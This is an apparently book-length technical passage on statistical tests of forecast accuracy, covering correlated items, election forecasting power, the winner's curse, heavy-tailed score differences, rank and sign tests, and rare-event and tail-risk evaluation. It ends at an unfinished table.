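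### Do many items in one year replace many years?

A retailer may forecast sales in 50 shops, and an election forecaster may forecast 50 states. These look like large samples, but a single event can affect all the items in a year. The political scientists Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for this. They derive it for the share of correct calls, but it also applies to score differences. With N items in each of T independent years, a variance of σ² for each item and a correlation of ρ between any two items in the same year, the variance of the overall mean is

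σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding items shrinks only the part with N in the denominator. The other part shrinks only as years pass. The effective number of independent items in one year is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ. For 50 items with ρ = 0.5, it is 50/25.5 = 1.96, so they are worth about two. A thousand items with the same correlation are still worth only two.

| Correlation within a year | Effective items per year, N = 50 | Limit for any number of items | Years for 80% power at effect size 0.3 |
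|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | none | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 50 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 44 |

Even a correlation of 0.02, which would be hard to notice in a plot, makes 50 items only as informative as about 25 independent ones. If an analyst treats 50 items with ρ = 0.5 as independent, the standard error is too small by a factor of about 5, and a 5 percent test rejects a true null hypothesis about 70 percent of the time, however many years the record covers.

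The correlation that matters is the one between the score differences, and it can be much lower than the correlation between the outcomes. If f is the forecast, g the baseline and y the outcome, the baseline's squared error minus the forecast's is (f − g)(2y − f − g). A shock s that raises sales in every shop therefore adds 2s(f − g) to each shop's difference. If the forecast is above the baseline in every shop, the shock moves all the differences in the same direction. If it is above in half of the shops and below by similar amounts in the others, the shock largely cancels out of the average. Fifty forecasts that differ from the baseline in ways specific to each shop are therefore much better evidence than one national forecast repeated 50 times.

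*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on comparing language models, makes the same kind of adjustment for test questions that come in related groups. It replaces each variance in its sample-size formula with one that allows for the grouping. For forecasts, the simplest approach is to average the score differences within each year and test the yearly averages. This requires no estimate of ρ and makes clear how many years of evidence there are.

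### Presidential elections

Grimmer and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to US presidential elections, which happen every four years. They compared a forecaster who picks the winner with a fixed probability to a pundit who flips a coin, and calculated how many elections must pass before the forecaster has a 95 percent chance of having called more winners. They assumed that elections are independent and that skill never changes, which makes each election as informative as possible.

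The main example is a forecaster who is right 75 percent of the time, based on the website FiveThirtyEight, which had called three of the previous four elections correctly. After one election, this forecaster is ahead of the pundit, who is right half the time, with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5 percent, behind with probability 12.5 percent, and otherwise level. The forecaster's chance of being ahead reaches 95 percent after 24 elections, or 96 years.

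This criterion differs from power because any lead counts, even one extra correct call. If two pundits both flip coins for 24 elections, each has about a 44 percent chance of finishing ahead of the other. A lead alone is therefore weak evidence of skill. A significance test limits the risk of such a false alarm to 5 percent, so it needs more data to detect a real improvement.

For a Diebold–Mariano test, let a wrong call score 1 and a correct call 0. The difference between the pundit's score and the 75 percent forecaster's has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.66, so the effect size is 0.38. By the 7.85 formula, the test needs 55 elections, or 220 years. After 24 elections, its power is only about 46 percent. The table compares the two criteria.

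| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections for a 95% chance of a better record | Elections for 80% power in a two-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 12 |
| 85% | 12 | 24 |
| 75% | 24 | 55 |
| 65% | 65 | 167 |
| 55% | 559 | 1,562 |

Comparing a forecaster with a pundit who flips coins takes more elections than necessary, because the pundit's luck adds noise. If the forecaster is right 75 percent of the time, it takes about 30 elections to detect the improvement by comparing their record directly with a 50 percent success rate.

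Telling two good forecasters apart takes many more forecasts than showing that one of them beats a naive baseline. If the true chance of the predicted result is 89 percent, a forecaster who always states 89 percent needs 7 elections to have a 95 percent chance of a better Brier score than one who always states 50 percent. To have the same chance of beating one who always states 85 percent, the forecaster needs 647 elections, which would take 2,588 years at one every four years.

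Grimmer and colleagues also tested whether state results help. They treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, simulated thousands of years of elections from it, and compared the model with four other forecasts. They considered two forecasts separated once the central 95 percent of simulated score gaps excluded zero, which again corresponds to only about 50 percent power. Separating the model from the others took 14 to 22 elections using state-level Brier scores, and 39 to more than 1,000 using errors in electoral votes. They also warn that a forecast can be better on the average state and worse at picking the president, since a few close states decide most elections.

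They conclude that the available data cannot support forecasters' claims of skill. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who works on election forecasts for *The Economist*, disagrees in part. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he argues that counting only wins and losses discards the margin of victory, which forecasters also predict. He writes that treating the 1984 or 1996 election as a coin flip would have been ridiculous because both were predictably one-sided. He also sees no reason to demand a 95 percent chance of a better score, though he considers this a minor point.

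Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster with 85 percent accuracy who started in 1980 could be shown to outperform a coin flipper only in 2028. They added that it would be even harder to show an improvement over a pundit who recognised the obvious elections. Gelman answered that his argument is based on vote margins, not on the share of winners called correctly.

How much the margin helps depends on the test. Suppose margins are normally distributed around a tie with a standard deviation of 8 points, and a forecast predicts them with an error of 4 points. It picks the winner 83 percent of the time. A Diebold–Mariano test against the coin flipper needs 28 elections if it uses only wins and losses. The same test on squared errors in the margin, against a baseline that always predicts a tie, still needs 26 because squared errors are noisy. But a test of whether the predicted and actual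 margins are correlated needs only about 8. Gelman is therefore right that a few decades can show that such a forecast contains information, though showing that its average score is better takes much longer.

Both sides agree that there are too few elections to choose between reasonable forecasts by their accuracy, which is the choice that matters more to readers of election forecasts. Gelman adds that the comparison is harder because the models and the conditions change from one election to the next. Grimmer and colleagues found that, over the four elections from 2008 to 2020, average errors were almost identical for forecasts based on polls (0.9 percentage points of the two-party vote) and forecasts based on the economy and similar factors (1.0 points). In *Political prediction and the wisdom of crowds*, Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) instead measure the profit of an imaginary trader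 who bets on a model's forecasts. No model beat the market on the headline contract, but some clearly did in less prominent races.

### Why significant results from weak tests overstate the improvement

When a test has low power, a forecast's advantage is significant only if the observed mean is far above its expected value, so significant results come from lucky samples. Suppose the monthly advantage has a true mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the months are independent. With 12 months, the standard error is 0.058, so the observed mean must exceed 1.96 × 0.058 = 0.113 to be significant. Every significant result in the forecast's favour then overstates the true advantage by a factor of more than two.

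| Months | Power | Average size of a significant mean difference (true value 0.05) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14% | 0.142 | 2.8 times |
| 24 | 23% | 0.104 | 2.1 times |
| 60 | 49% | 0.071 | 1.4 times |
| 126 | 80% | 0.056 | 1.1 times |

Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) shows mathematically that it always falls as power rises. The paper also shows that when power is below 50 percent, the confidence intervals of significant results contain the true value less often than they should. Lowering the significance level reduces power and can make the overstatement worse.

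*The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimated a median power of 13 percent for a large set of clinical trials. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9. With even less power, the direction of the result also becomes unreliable. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a calculation by Gelman and Carlin for a study with 6 percent power, in which significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and 24 percent had the wrong sign. In a forecast evaluation with that little power, about one in four significant results would favour the worse forecast.

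The error can carry over into later evaluations. If an analyst plans a second evaluation from a significant twelve-month mean of 0.142, the apparent effect size is 0.71 and the formula gives 16 months. The true effect size is 0.25, so a test on 16 months has a power of about 17 percent. The second evaluation will probably fail to reject, and people may conclude that the forecast has become worse when the first estimate was simply too high.

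The mean difference is biased in this way when analysts report or act on it only if the test rejects. An evaluator comparing forecasts over several periods should therefore keep the mean difference from every period, including those in which the test did not reject.

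## What happens when a few extreme errors dominate the scores?

The sample-size formula in the previous section treats the standard deviation of the score differences as fixed, but in some fields it does not stabilize as the record grows. Exchange rates, insurance claims and rainfall occasionally produce a value so large that it outweighs the rest of the record. If such values are common enough, the Diebold–Mariano statistic does not become normally distributed even in a very long record.

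### The tail index

The tail index κ describes how quickly extreme values become rare. For large x,

P(|d| > x) ≈ C / x^κ,

where C is a constant. With κ = 4, a difference ten times as large is 10,000 times as rare. With κ = 1.5, it is only 32 times as rare.

The mean of d² is the integral of 2x · P(|d| > x) over all positive x. For large x the integrand behaves like x^(1−κ), so if κ is below 2, the integral is infinite and so is the variance of d. The mean of d exists as long as κ is above 1. Every actual record has a finite sample variance, but it jumps whenever a new extreme arrives and keeps growing as the record gets longer.

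The largest of n differences with tail index κ is typically about n^(1/κ) in size. If the variance is finite, the sum of n differences with mean zero grows like √n and eventually far exceeds the largest one. If κ = 1.5, the sum also grows like n^(1/κ), so a single difference can remain a sizeable share of it however long the record is.

A single extreme loss difference dominates the standard error as well as the mean. If one difference equals D and the other n − 1 are close to zero, the mean and the standard error are both about D/n, so the statistic is about 1 however large D is. In the invented year of monthly differences, raising the best month's difference from 0.40 to 20 would lower the uncorrected statistic from 1.80 to 1.09.

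### How the score shapes the tail

The tail of the score difference depends on both the score and the data. Let f be the forecast, g the baseline and y the outcome. Suppose first that f and g stay within a limited range while y can be extremely large.

A Brier score lies between 0 and 1, so the difference between two of them lies between −1 and 1 and always has finite variance.

For the CRPS, with F and G as the two cumulative distributions,

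d = ∫ (G(x) − F(x)) (G(x) + F(x) − 2·1{y ≤ x}) dx.

The second factor lies between −2 and 2, so d can never exceed twice the area between the two distribution curves, even if y is enormous. A single forecast's CRPS has no such bound. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) shows that, for large outcomes, its upper tail matches that of the outcome. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the part they share. The difference in quantile scores is also bounded, and is at most the distance between the two stated quantiles.

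For squared error, the loss differential between forecasts f and g of an outcome y is d = (f − g)(2y − f − g). The y² terms cancel, so d is linear in y and has the same tail index as y.

For the log score of two normal forecasts with means f and g and standard deviations s and t,

d = log(t/s) + (y − g)²/(2t²) − (y − f)²/(2s²).

The y² terms cancel only if s = t. Otherwise d grows quadratically in y, so d exceeds x when y exceeds roughly √x, and the tail index of d is half that of y. If the outcome has a tail index of 3, its variance is finite, but the log-score difference then has an index of 1.5 and an infinite variance.

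The table shows the score differences between a normal forecast with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a normal baseline with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The Brier score is for the event that the outcome exceeds 3.

| Score | Outcome 2 | Outcome 10 | Outcome 100 | Tail index of d if the outcome's is κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.004 | −0.084 | −0.084 | none, d is bounded |
| CRPS | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 | none, d is bounded |
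| Squared error | 3 | 19 | 199 | κ |
| Log score | 0.69 | −27.3 | −3,650 | κ/2 |

At an outcome of 100, the forecast scores slightly better than the baseline on the CRPS and much better on squared error, but far worse on the log score, because its narrow distribution gave such an outcome almost no probability. If both forecasts were Student's t distributions, the log-score difference would grow only with the logarithm of the outcome, and its variance would normally be finite.

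These limits assume that the forecasts themselves stay in a limited range, which a no-change baseline does not do. Suppose the outcomes are independent with mean zero, the forecast is always zero and the baseline repeats the last outcome. The difference in squared errors is

d = (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² − yₜ² = yₜ₋₁² − 2yₜyₜ₋₁.

Against a no-change baseline, a squared outcome remains in d, so the tail index of d is κ/2. If outcomes have an index of 3, as the economist Xavier Gabaix and colleagues proposed for stock returns, the variance of d is infinite against this baseline and finite against the historical average. Absolute error would avoid the infinite variance, since the difference in absolute errors is at most the distance between the two forecasts, which has an index of 3 here.

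The problem is worse for volatility forecasts. If returns have a tail index of 3, their squares have an index of 1.5, and the squared error of a forecast of those squares may have an index of 0.75. The expected score then does not exist, so the hypothesis of equal expected scores is meaningless. In her thesis, *Three Essays on Financial Risk Management and Fat Tails*, Yamashita (2020) examined several published comparisons of variance forecasts and concluded that the score differences probably had infinite variance, especially under squared error. Most of the index estimates she reported in *Forecast Comparison Tests Under Fat-Tails* (2021) were below 2.

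An analyst could therefore choose a bounded score such as the CRPS to keep the test well behaved, but the CRPS changes little when a forecaster gets the extremes wrong. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, treat the Diebold–Mariano test as a choice between two probability densities. If one of them is the true density and the observations are independent, the most powerful test uses the difference in log scores, and the log score has the heaviest tail in the table. However, a proper score with a heavier tail doesn't settle which forecast describes the extremes better. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper score can reliably separate forecasts by their tail behaviour. Someone who would be ruined by an outcome of 100 should still not pick the CRPS just because its test is more reliable.

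### What infinite variance does to the test

Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, worked out how the test behaves when the tail index is between 1 and 2. If the expected difference is zero, the statistic still approaches a fixed distribution as the record grows, but not the normal one. The limit is a ratio of two related random quantities, one from the sum of the differences and one from the sum of their squares. Its shape depends on the tail index, on how extreme differences cluster in time, and on what share of them are gains.

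The balance between extreme gains and extreme losses matters most. When the expected difference is zero because many small losses offset a few enormous gains, most samples contain fewer or smaller gains than the long-run average requires. The observed mean is then usually below zero, and the standard error is too small. If 90 percent of the extreme differences are gains and the differences are independent, the paper's formula gives the limiting statistic a mean of about −0.1 for a tail index of 1.9, −0.6 for 1.5 and −4.7 for 1.1. A valid test needs this mean to be zero.

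Frederiksen and colleagues simulated 10,000 records for each setting. The forecasts were equally accurate, and successive differences had a correlation of 0.5. In the skewed settings, 90 percent of the extreme differences had the same sign. The table gives the percentage of records in which a test at the 5 percent level falsely rejected equal accuracy.

| Tail index | Usual test, symmetric, n = 1,000 | Usual test, skewed, n = 1,000 | Usual test, skewed, n = 100,000 | Subsampling, skewed, n = 1,000 | Subsampling, skewed, n = 100,000 |
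|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.9 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 50.4 | 15.1 |
| 1.3 | 6.1 | 35.2 | 33.0 | 15.3 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 6.8 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 1.7 | 7.4 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 1.9 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The 70 percent figure in the paper's abstract occurs only when the index is close to 1 and the extremes are strongly one-sided. With symmetric extremes, the usual test rejected between 3 and 8 percent of the time at every index and sample size, so infinite variance alone did little harm. At an index of 1.5, the paper's estimate for its own exchange-rate data, skewed extremes led to false rejections 16 to 18 percent of the time, and a record a hundred times as long barely lowered that rate.

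### Subsampling

As a remedy, Frederiksen and colleagues recommend subsampling, which replaces the normal cutoffs with cutoffs taken from the record itself. Yamashita had also proposed it for this test.

1. Compute T, the sum of all n score differences divided by the square root of the sum of their squares.
2. Choose a block length b. The paper uses 1.5√n, rounded down, which is 47 for n = 1,000.
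3. Compute the same statistic for every run of b consecutive differences. With n = 1,000 there are 954 overlapping runs.
4. Find the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of these block statistics. Reject equal accuracy if T lies outside them.

Each block is a short record of the same process. If the expected difference is zero, its statistic has roughly the same distribution as T, including any skew and dependence over time, so the analyst needs neither the tail index nor the long-run variance. If one forecast is better, T grows with the length of the whole record, while the block statistics grow only with the much shorter block length, so T eventually falls outside their range.

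In the simulations, subsampling did much better than the usual test at an index of 1.5 or more. At 1.1, it still rejected half the time with 1,000 observations, a very long record for most forecasters. Subsampling is unsuitable for short records. With 40 quarters, each block is nine quarters long, so only about four fit without overlapping, and the highest 2.5 percent of the 32 overlapping blocks is a single block. When the variance was finite, the two tests had broadly similar power.

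It is also hard to tell whether the tail index is below 2. The common Hill estimate takes the largest differences in absolute value, averages the logarithms of their ratios to a threshold, and inverts the average. It uses perhaps only the top few percent of the record, so several dozen forecasts are far from enough.

### Exchange-rate risk

Frederiksen and colleagues applied both tests to daily changes in the South Korean won against the US dollar from 2000 to 2025, covering 6,333 days. They used the quantile score to measure how accurately ten methods forecast the 5 percent quantile of each day's change, a common measure of risk. Three methods were naive and took the quantile from the last 125, 250 or 500 days. The other seven were statistical models, most of which estimate the next day's volatility from recent returns.

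By the usual test, one of the volatility models was significantly better than all nine competitors. With subsampling, it was still significantly better than the six other models, but the test did not reject equal accuracy against any of the three naive methods.

| Naive method | Usual statistic (cutoff 1.96) | Subsampling statistic T | Subsampling cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 125 days | 2.96 | 3.42 | −1.98 and 3.61 |
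| Last 250 days | 3.20 | 3.98 | −2.11 and 4.89 |
| Last 500 days | 3.76 | 5.23 | −2.09 and 6.29 |

According to the paper, heavy, skewed tails probably explain the disagreement. In the comparison with the 500-day method, the estimated tail index was about 1.5, and about 86 percent of the most extreme differences favoured the model.

That explanation seems incomplete. When the extremes are mostly gains, the skew pushes the statistic below zero and should cause false rejections in favour of the naive method, but the observed statistics were well above zero. Extremes also cannot explain an upper cutoff of 6.29. A block with a single dominant gain has a T of about 1, and T can never exceed the square root of the number of days that contribute to it, so 6.29 requires at least 40 of the 119 days in a block. The model must therefore have gained steadily in some stretches of several months. The usual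 test, which allowed for dependence over 20 days, may have missed some of this persistence. Either way, its p-values look too small, but the data still favour the model, and the 125-day method came close to a rejection.

### Counting wins

Another way to deal with extreme differences is to ignore their size and count only wins, as the sign test does. If wins and losses are equally likely and the occasions are independent, every sequence of wins and losses has the same probability.

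The invented year had 8 wins in 12 months. At least 8 wins occur in 495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 794 of the 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences of wins and losses, so the one-sided p-value is 19.4 percent. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level needs at least 10 wins to favor the forecast. The p-value would be the same if the best month's gain had been 20 instead of 0.40.

DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, turn the sign test into a graph. A line moves up one step when forecast A is closer to the outcome and down one step when forecast B is. If each is equally likely to be closer, the line should end within about 2√N steps of zero after N forecasts, 95 percent of the time. For 192 monthly forecasts the limit is about 27 steps, and to exceed it, A must be closer in about 57 percent of the months.

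DelSole and Tippett compared forecasts of sea surface temperature in the part of the tropical Pacific used to track El Niño, made about two and a half months ahead by a group of North American climate models. They corrected each model for its average error in 1982–1998 and began the comparison in 1999. One model, CFSv2, fell significantly behind all the others within a few years. Other researchers had already traced its problem to new satellite data that entered the system in late 1998. When DelSole and Tippett started the graph in 1982, its slope changed visibly around 2000. An analyst who knew nothing about the satellites could have spotted this break, which a single average over the whole period would have hidden.

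The study also included a simple baseline, a linear regression on the latest available monthly temperature. From 1999 to 2014, it significantly beat the average of the climate models and every individual model except two Canadian ones. In a separate comparison over 2011–2014, with updated bias corrections, it significantly beat only one model, though four years of data give the test little power.

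The test assumes independent forecasts, but DelSole and Tippett found errors that were still correlated after 12 months. None of the corrections they tried fully removed the problem, so they applied the test anyway and redefined its null hypothesis as independent 50–50 trials. They argue that a rejection is useful even if it reflects persistence, because a forecast that has been better lately is then likely to stay better for a while. Recent success is a fair reason to give a forecast more weight next month, but not evidence that it is better in the long run. The tests also don't yield a clean ranking. One model was not significantly different from a second, nor the second from a third, yet the first was significantly better than the third.

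### Ranks and random signs

The signed-rank test replaces the size of each difference with its rank, so an extreme one counts only as the largest. A permutation test keeps the actual sizes. *Exact Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy* (Luger, 2004) starts from the hypothesis that the two forecasts' errors are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. The score differences are then symmetric around zero, so a gain of 0.40 was as likely as a loss of 0.40. The analyst keeps the absolute values, assigns plus and minus signs at random many times, and counts how often the total is at least as large as the observed one. With twelve months, the analyst can check all 4,096 combinations of signs. The total is 1.20 or more in 267 of them, so the one-sided p-value is 6.5 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for the corrected Diebold–Mariano test.

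The method works even when the variance or the mean is not finite, and it allows volatility to change over time. For forecasts h steps ahead, Luger splits the record into h series, each containing every h-th difference, and uses the largest of their test statistics. In his simulations with 8 to 64 forecasts, the original Diebold–Mariano test rejected a true null hypothesis more than 20 percent of the time in some two-step settings, while the permutation test kept to 5 percent. For one-step forecasts, the permutation test had almost the same power as a Diebold–Mariano test with corrected cutoffs, and its power was slightly lower for two-step forecasts. The simulated errors were normal, however, so these results don't measure power with heavy tails.

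The permutation test assumes symmetry, which is a strong assumption. The simulations by Frederiksen and colleagues suggest that the usual test already works reasonably well in long records with symmetric extremes. The usual test fails when extremes are one-sided, but the differences are then asymmetric, so a permutation test may reject because of the skew even though the expected difference is zero. The permutation test's main advantage is in short records, where it replaces an approximation with an exact calculation.

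### Winning most months and losing on average

Suppose another forecast gains 0.10 over its baseline in each of ten months and loses 0.80 in each of the other two. Its total for the year is 1.00 − 1.60 = −0.60, an average loss of 0.05 per month. The table gives one-sided p-values, in percent, for the hypothesis that the forecast is better. The middle column uses the original invented year with its best gain raised from 0.40 to 20.

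| Test | Invented year | Best gain raised to 20 | Ten small wins, two large losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected Diebold–Mariano test | 5.6 | 16 | 68 |
| Permutation test | 6.5 | 6.3 | 74 |
| Signed-rank test | 7.2 | 7.2 | 12 |
| Sign test | 19.4 | 19.4 | 1.9 |

In the last column, the sign test rejects in favour of a forecast that did worse on average. The rejection is valid, since the forecast probably does win more often than it loses, but a shop that loses money on every unit of error would have done better with the baseline. The opposite problem arises with a forecast that is slightly worse than the no-change baseline in calm months and much better in a crisis. The sign test only counts wins, so it gives no extra weight to the few months in which the forecast is valuable.

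The sign test is suitable when each win matters about equally, but it is not a substitute for the Diebold–Mariano test when extreme errors make that test unreliable. If the average score matters and one or two occasions dominate it, no test can make up for the lack of information in the record. The analyst can still report the mean difference with and without those occasions to show how much the conclusion depends on them.

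## What happens when the forecasts differ mainly on rare events?

Suppose a naive baseline puts the chance of a severe flood at 5 percent every year and a forecaster puts it at 1 percent. In a year without a flood, the baseline's log score is 0.051 and the forecaster's is 0.010, so she gains 0.041. In a year with a flood, the scores are 3.00 and 4.61, so she loses 1.61, which cancels the gains of 39 flood-free years. The two forecasts are equally good if the true chance is 2.5 percent.

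At that chance of a flood, 60 percent of 20-year records contain no flood. All 20 score differences in such a record equal 0.041, so their estimated variance is zero and the Diebold–Mariano statistic is infinite. The forecaster seems certain to beat the baseline, although she has no advantage.

| Floods in 20 years | Probability of this record if the true chance is 2.5% | Mean score difference | t statistic |
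|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.3% | 0.041 | infinite |
| 1 | 30.9% | −0.041 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 7.5% | −0.124 | −1.09 |
| 3 | 1.2% | −0.206 | −1.53 |
| 4 | 0.1% | −0.289 | −1.91 |

The two-sided cutoff is 2.09, so the baseline can win significantly only if the record contains at least five floods, which happens in about one record in 10,000. The forecaster can also win when her forecast is worse than the baseline. If the true chance of a flood is 5 percent, exactly matching the baseline, 36 percent of 20-year records still contain no flood.

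An analyst might notice a variance of exactly zero, but real forecasts change a little from year to year. If the gains in quiet years had a standard deviation of 0.01, the statistic would be about 18, and the output would look normal.

Twenty years without the event are weak evidence that the forecaster is better than the baseline. Such a run has a probability of 82 percent if the forecaster is right and 36 percent if the baseline is right, a ratio of 2.3. The test still gives a nearly conclusive result because it estimates the variation in the scores from a record without the event that would cause that variation.

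### Counting events instead of years

When each forecast gives a constant probability, the number of events is the only feature of the data that affects the mean score difference. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, use this fact to avoid the normal approximation. They calculate an exact confidence interval for the event's probability from the binomial distribution, convert it into an interval for the expected score difference, and prefer a forecast only if that interval excludes zero.

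After 20 years without a flood, the exact 95 percent interval for the yearly chance runs from 0 to 16.8 percent. That range includes the break-even chance of 2.5 percent, so the record isn't enough to tell which forecast is better. The upper limit would fall below 2.5 percent only after 146 years without a flood. If the baseline is right, the 7.85 formula shows that 80 percent power would require about 600 years of data, which would include about 30 floods.

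Forecasting many places at once gives more data, but not necessarily enough to choose between two forecasts. Serafini and colleagues consider 10,000 map cells, where one forecast gives each cell a 0.1 percent chance of an earthquake and the other gives a third of that. With the log score, the exact method selects the higher forecast if at least 12 cells have an earthquake and the lower one if at most one does. If the higher forecast is right, the method selects it 30 percent of the time and otherwise almost always selects neither. If the lower forecast is right, the method selects it 15 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that cells are independent, but earthquakes tend to cluster, so a real map would contain even less information.

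The choice of score also matters more for small probabilities. The expected Brier score depends on the absolute distance between the forecast and the true probability, so if the true chance is 0.1 percent, a forecast of zero has a better expected score than any forecast above 0.2 percent. The log score depends on relative differences, and its penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite if the event happens. In the flood example, the break-even chance is 2.5 percent for the log score and 3 percent for the Brier score, so the two scores rank the forecasts differently in expectation if the true chance is in between.

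### Prediction intervals and quantiles

Forecasts of quantities can have the same problem. A common score for a prediction interval, called the interval score, is

width of the interval + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses it,

where α is the probability that a correct interval leaves outside, such as 0.05 for a 95 percent interval. The score difference between a baseline and a forecast is therefore

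d = (baseline's width − forecast's width) + (2/α) × (baseline's miss − forecast's miss).

The interval widths are known before the outcome, so, as Coelho points out, the score difference is also known in advance unless the outcome falls outside at least one interval.

For example, suppose the baseline's 95 percent interval runs from 80 to 120 and the forecast's from 90 to 110. If the outcome is between 90 and 110, d is 40 − 20 = 20. If it is 115, the forecast misses by 5 and d is 20 − 40 × 5 = −180. If it is 120 or more, d is −380. The variance of d is finite here, unlike in the cases in the previous section, so the difficulty comes only from the rarity of the misses.

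The quantile score has the same structure. The scores of two forecasts of a 99 percent quantile differ by a known amount whenever the outcome stays below both forecasts.

Each miss occurs with a probability of roughly α and shifts the score difference by an amount proportional to 1/α, so the variance of the difference is roughly proportional to α × (1/α)² = 1/α. As α falls, the number of forecasts needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, while the number of misses needed stays roughly constant.

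In one of Coelho's examples, the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. One interval is exactly right and the other is too narrow, by 0.39 standard deviations at each end at the 80 percent level and 0.19 at the 99 percent level. The table shows the results of the 7.85 formula for this example.

| Intervals | Forecasts for 80% power | Expected misses of the narrower interval |
|---|---|---|
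| 80% | 210 | 78 |
| 95% | 1,430 | 126 |
| 99% | 8,470 | 146 |

The number of forecasts is about forty times larger for the 99 percent intervals than for the 80 percent intervals, but the number of misses is less than twice as large. At 250 trading days a year, it takes about 34 years to collect 8,470 daily forecasts.

A better test cannot avoid this growth. Coelho proves that for some pairs of forecasts, the number of misses every test needs does not fall as α falls, even when the outcomes are bounded. If the expected score difference is 0.35 times the gap between the intervals' endpoints, which is typical of his data, the bound implies that keeping both kinds of error to 5 percent takes at least 510 forecasts at the 95 percent level and 2,600 at the 99 percent level.

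### Why the narrower interval wins too often

The narrower interval scores slightly better on most occasions and much worse on a few. It tends to look better in a short record because the record may include none of those few, as with the one-sided extremes in the previous section.

Coelho simulated two forecasters with equal expected interval scores, one with narrower intervals. The table gives the percentage of records, each with 250 forecasts and heavy-tailed outcomes, in which a two-sided 5 percent test rejected equal expected scores in favour of each forecaster. A correct test would do so 2.5 percent of the time for each.

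| Intervals | Expected misses of the narrower interval | Usual test favours narrower | Usual test favours wider | Periodogram test favours narrower | Bootstrap test favours narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 18 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 98% | 8 | 13.5 | 0.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |

The problem can occur even when a record contains misses. In a similar simulation with normal outcomes and 99 percent intervals, more than 99.9 percent of records had at least one miss, but the usual test still favoured the narrower interval 12 percent of the time. In every setting with fewer than 25 expected misses, the test favoured the narrower interval more than twice as often as it should.

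The small-sample correction of Harvey and colleagues and the periodogram test barely help because they improve the variance estimate, while the main problem is the skew of the score differences. The bootstrap test handles the skew better. It creates many artificial records by sampling occasions from the real one with replacement, recalculates the statistic for each, and takes the cutoffs from those recalculated values. If the score differences are dependent over time, the analyst should resample blocks of consecutive occasions.

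Resampling can't add an event that the record lacks, so the bootstrap doesn't help with the 20 quiet years. Such records occur 60 percent of the time when the two forecasts are equally good, so a test that always rejected in them would be invalid, with a size of at least 60 percent. Coelho proves more generally that when the expected number of misses is small, any test that strictly controls its errors has almost no power, and the extra rejections of the Diebold–Mariano test are errors.

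The usual test works well when there are many misses. In Coelho's simulations with enough forecasts for 80 percent power, it detected the worse forecaster 74 to 84 percent of the time and never favoured the wrong one. He recommends reporting how many times the score difference departed from its known value, which anyone can count from the forecasts and outcomes.

### Financial risk forecasts

Banks forecast value-at-risk, a low quantile of the next day's return, and expected shortfall, the average return on days worse than that quantile. A forecast that predicts smaller losses is less cautious, like a prediction interval that is too narrow.

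Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, simulated daily returns with heavy tails and changing volatility, and compared the true model with one that had the right volatility but wrongly assumed normal tails. In a simpler version with constant volatility, the true 1 percent value-at-risk for a $1 million portfolio is a loss of $26,147, while the normal model gives $22,995. The table shows the percentage of two-sided 5 percent Diebold–Mariano tests on the quantile score that favoured each model.

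| Days | 1% quantile: true model | 1% quantile: wrong model | 10% quantile: true model | 10% quantile: wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 26.9 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 33.4 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 47.6 | 0.0 |
| 2,500 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 72.7 | 0.0 |

With one year of forecasts of the 1 percent quantile, about 95 percent of the significant results favoured the wrong model. Even with ten years, the test identified the true model only 9 percent of the time. Scoring value-at-risk and expected shortfall together raised this rate to 34 percent with ten years of data, but it was only 1 percent with one year.

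Bauer also considered a bank that understates its risk on purpose by submitting the 2.5 percent quantile as its 1 percent quantile. The test detected this 5 percent of the time after one year and 37 percent after four. An overly cautious bank that submitted the 0.5 percent quantile was easier to catch, with a detection rate of 14 percent after one year. A regulator who relied on one-year tests would therefore tend to favour banks that understate their risk.

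With real data, no one knows for certain which forecast is better, but a result from one period can be checked against the others. Coelho did this with six standard risk models for seven stock indices, using returns from 2000 to 2026. He compared every pair of models in separate 250-day windows and checked whether each significant result agreed with the ranking on all the other days.

| | 2.5% level | 1% level |
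|---|---|---|
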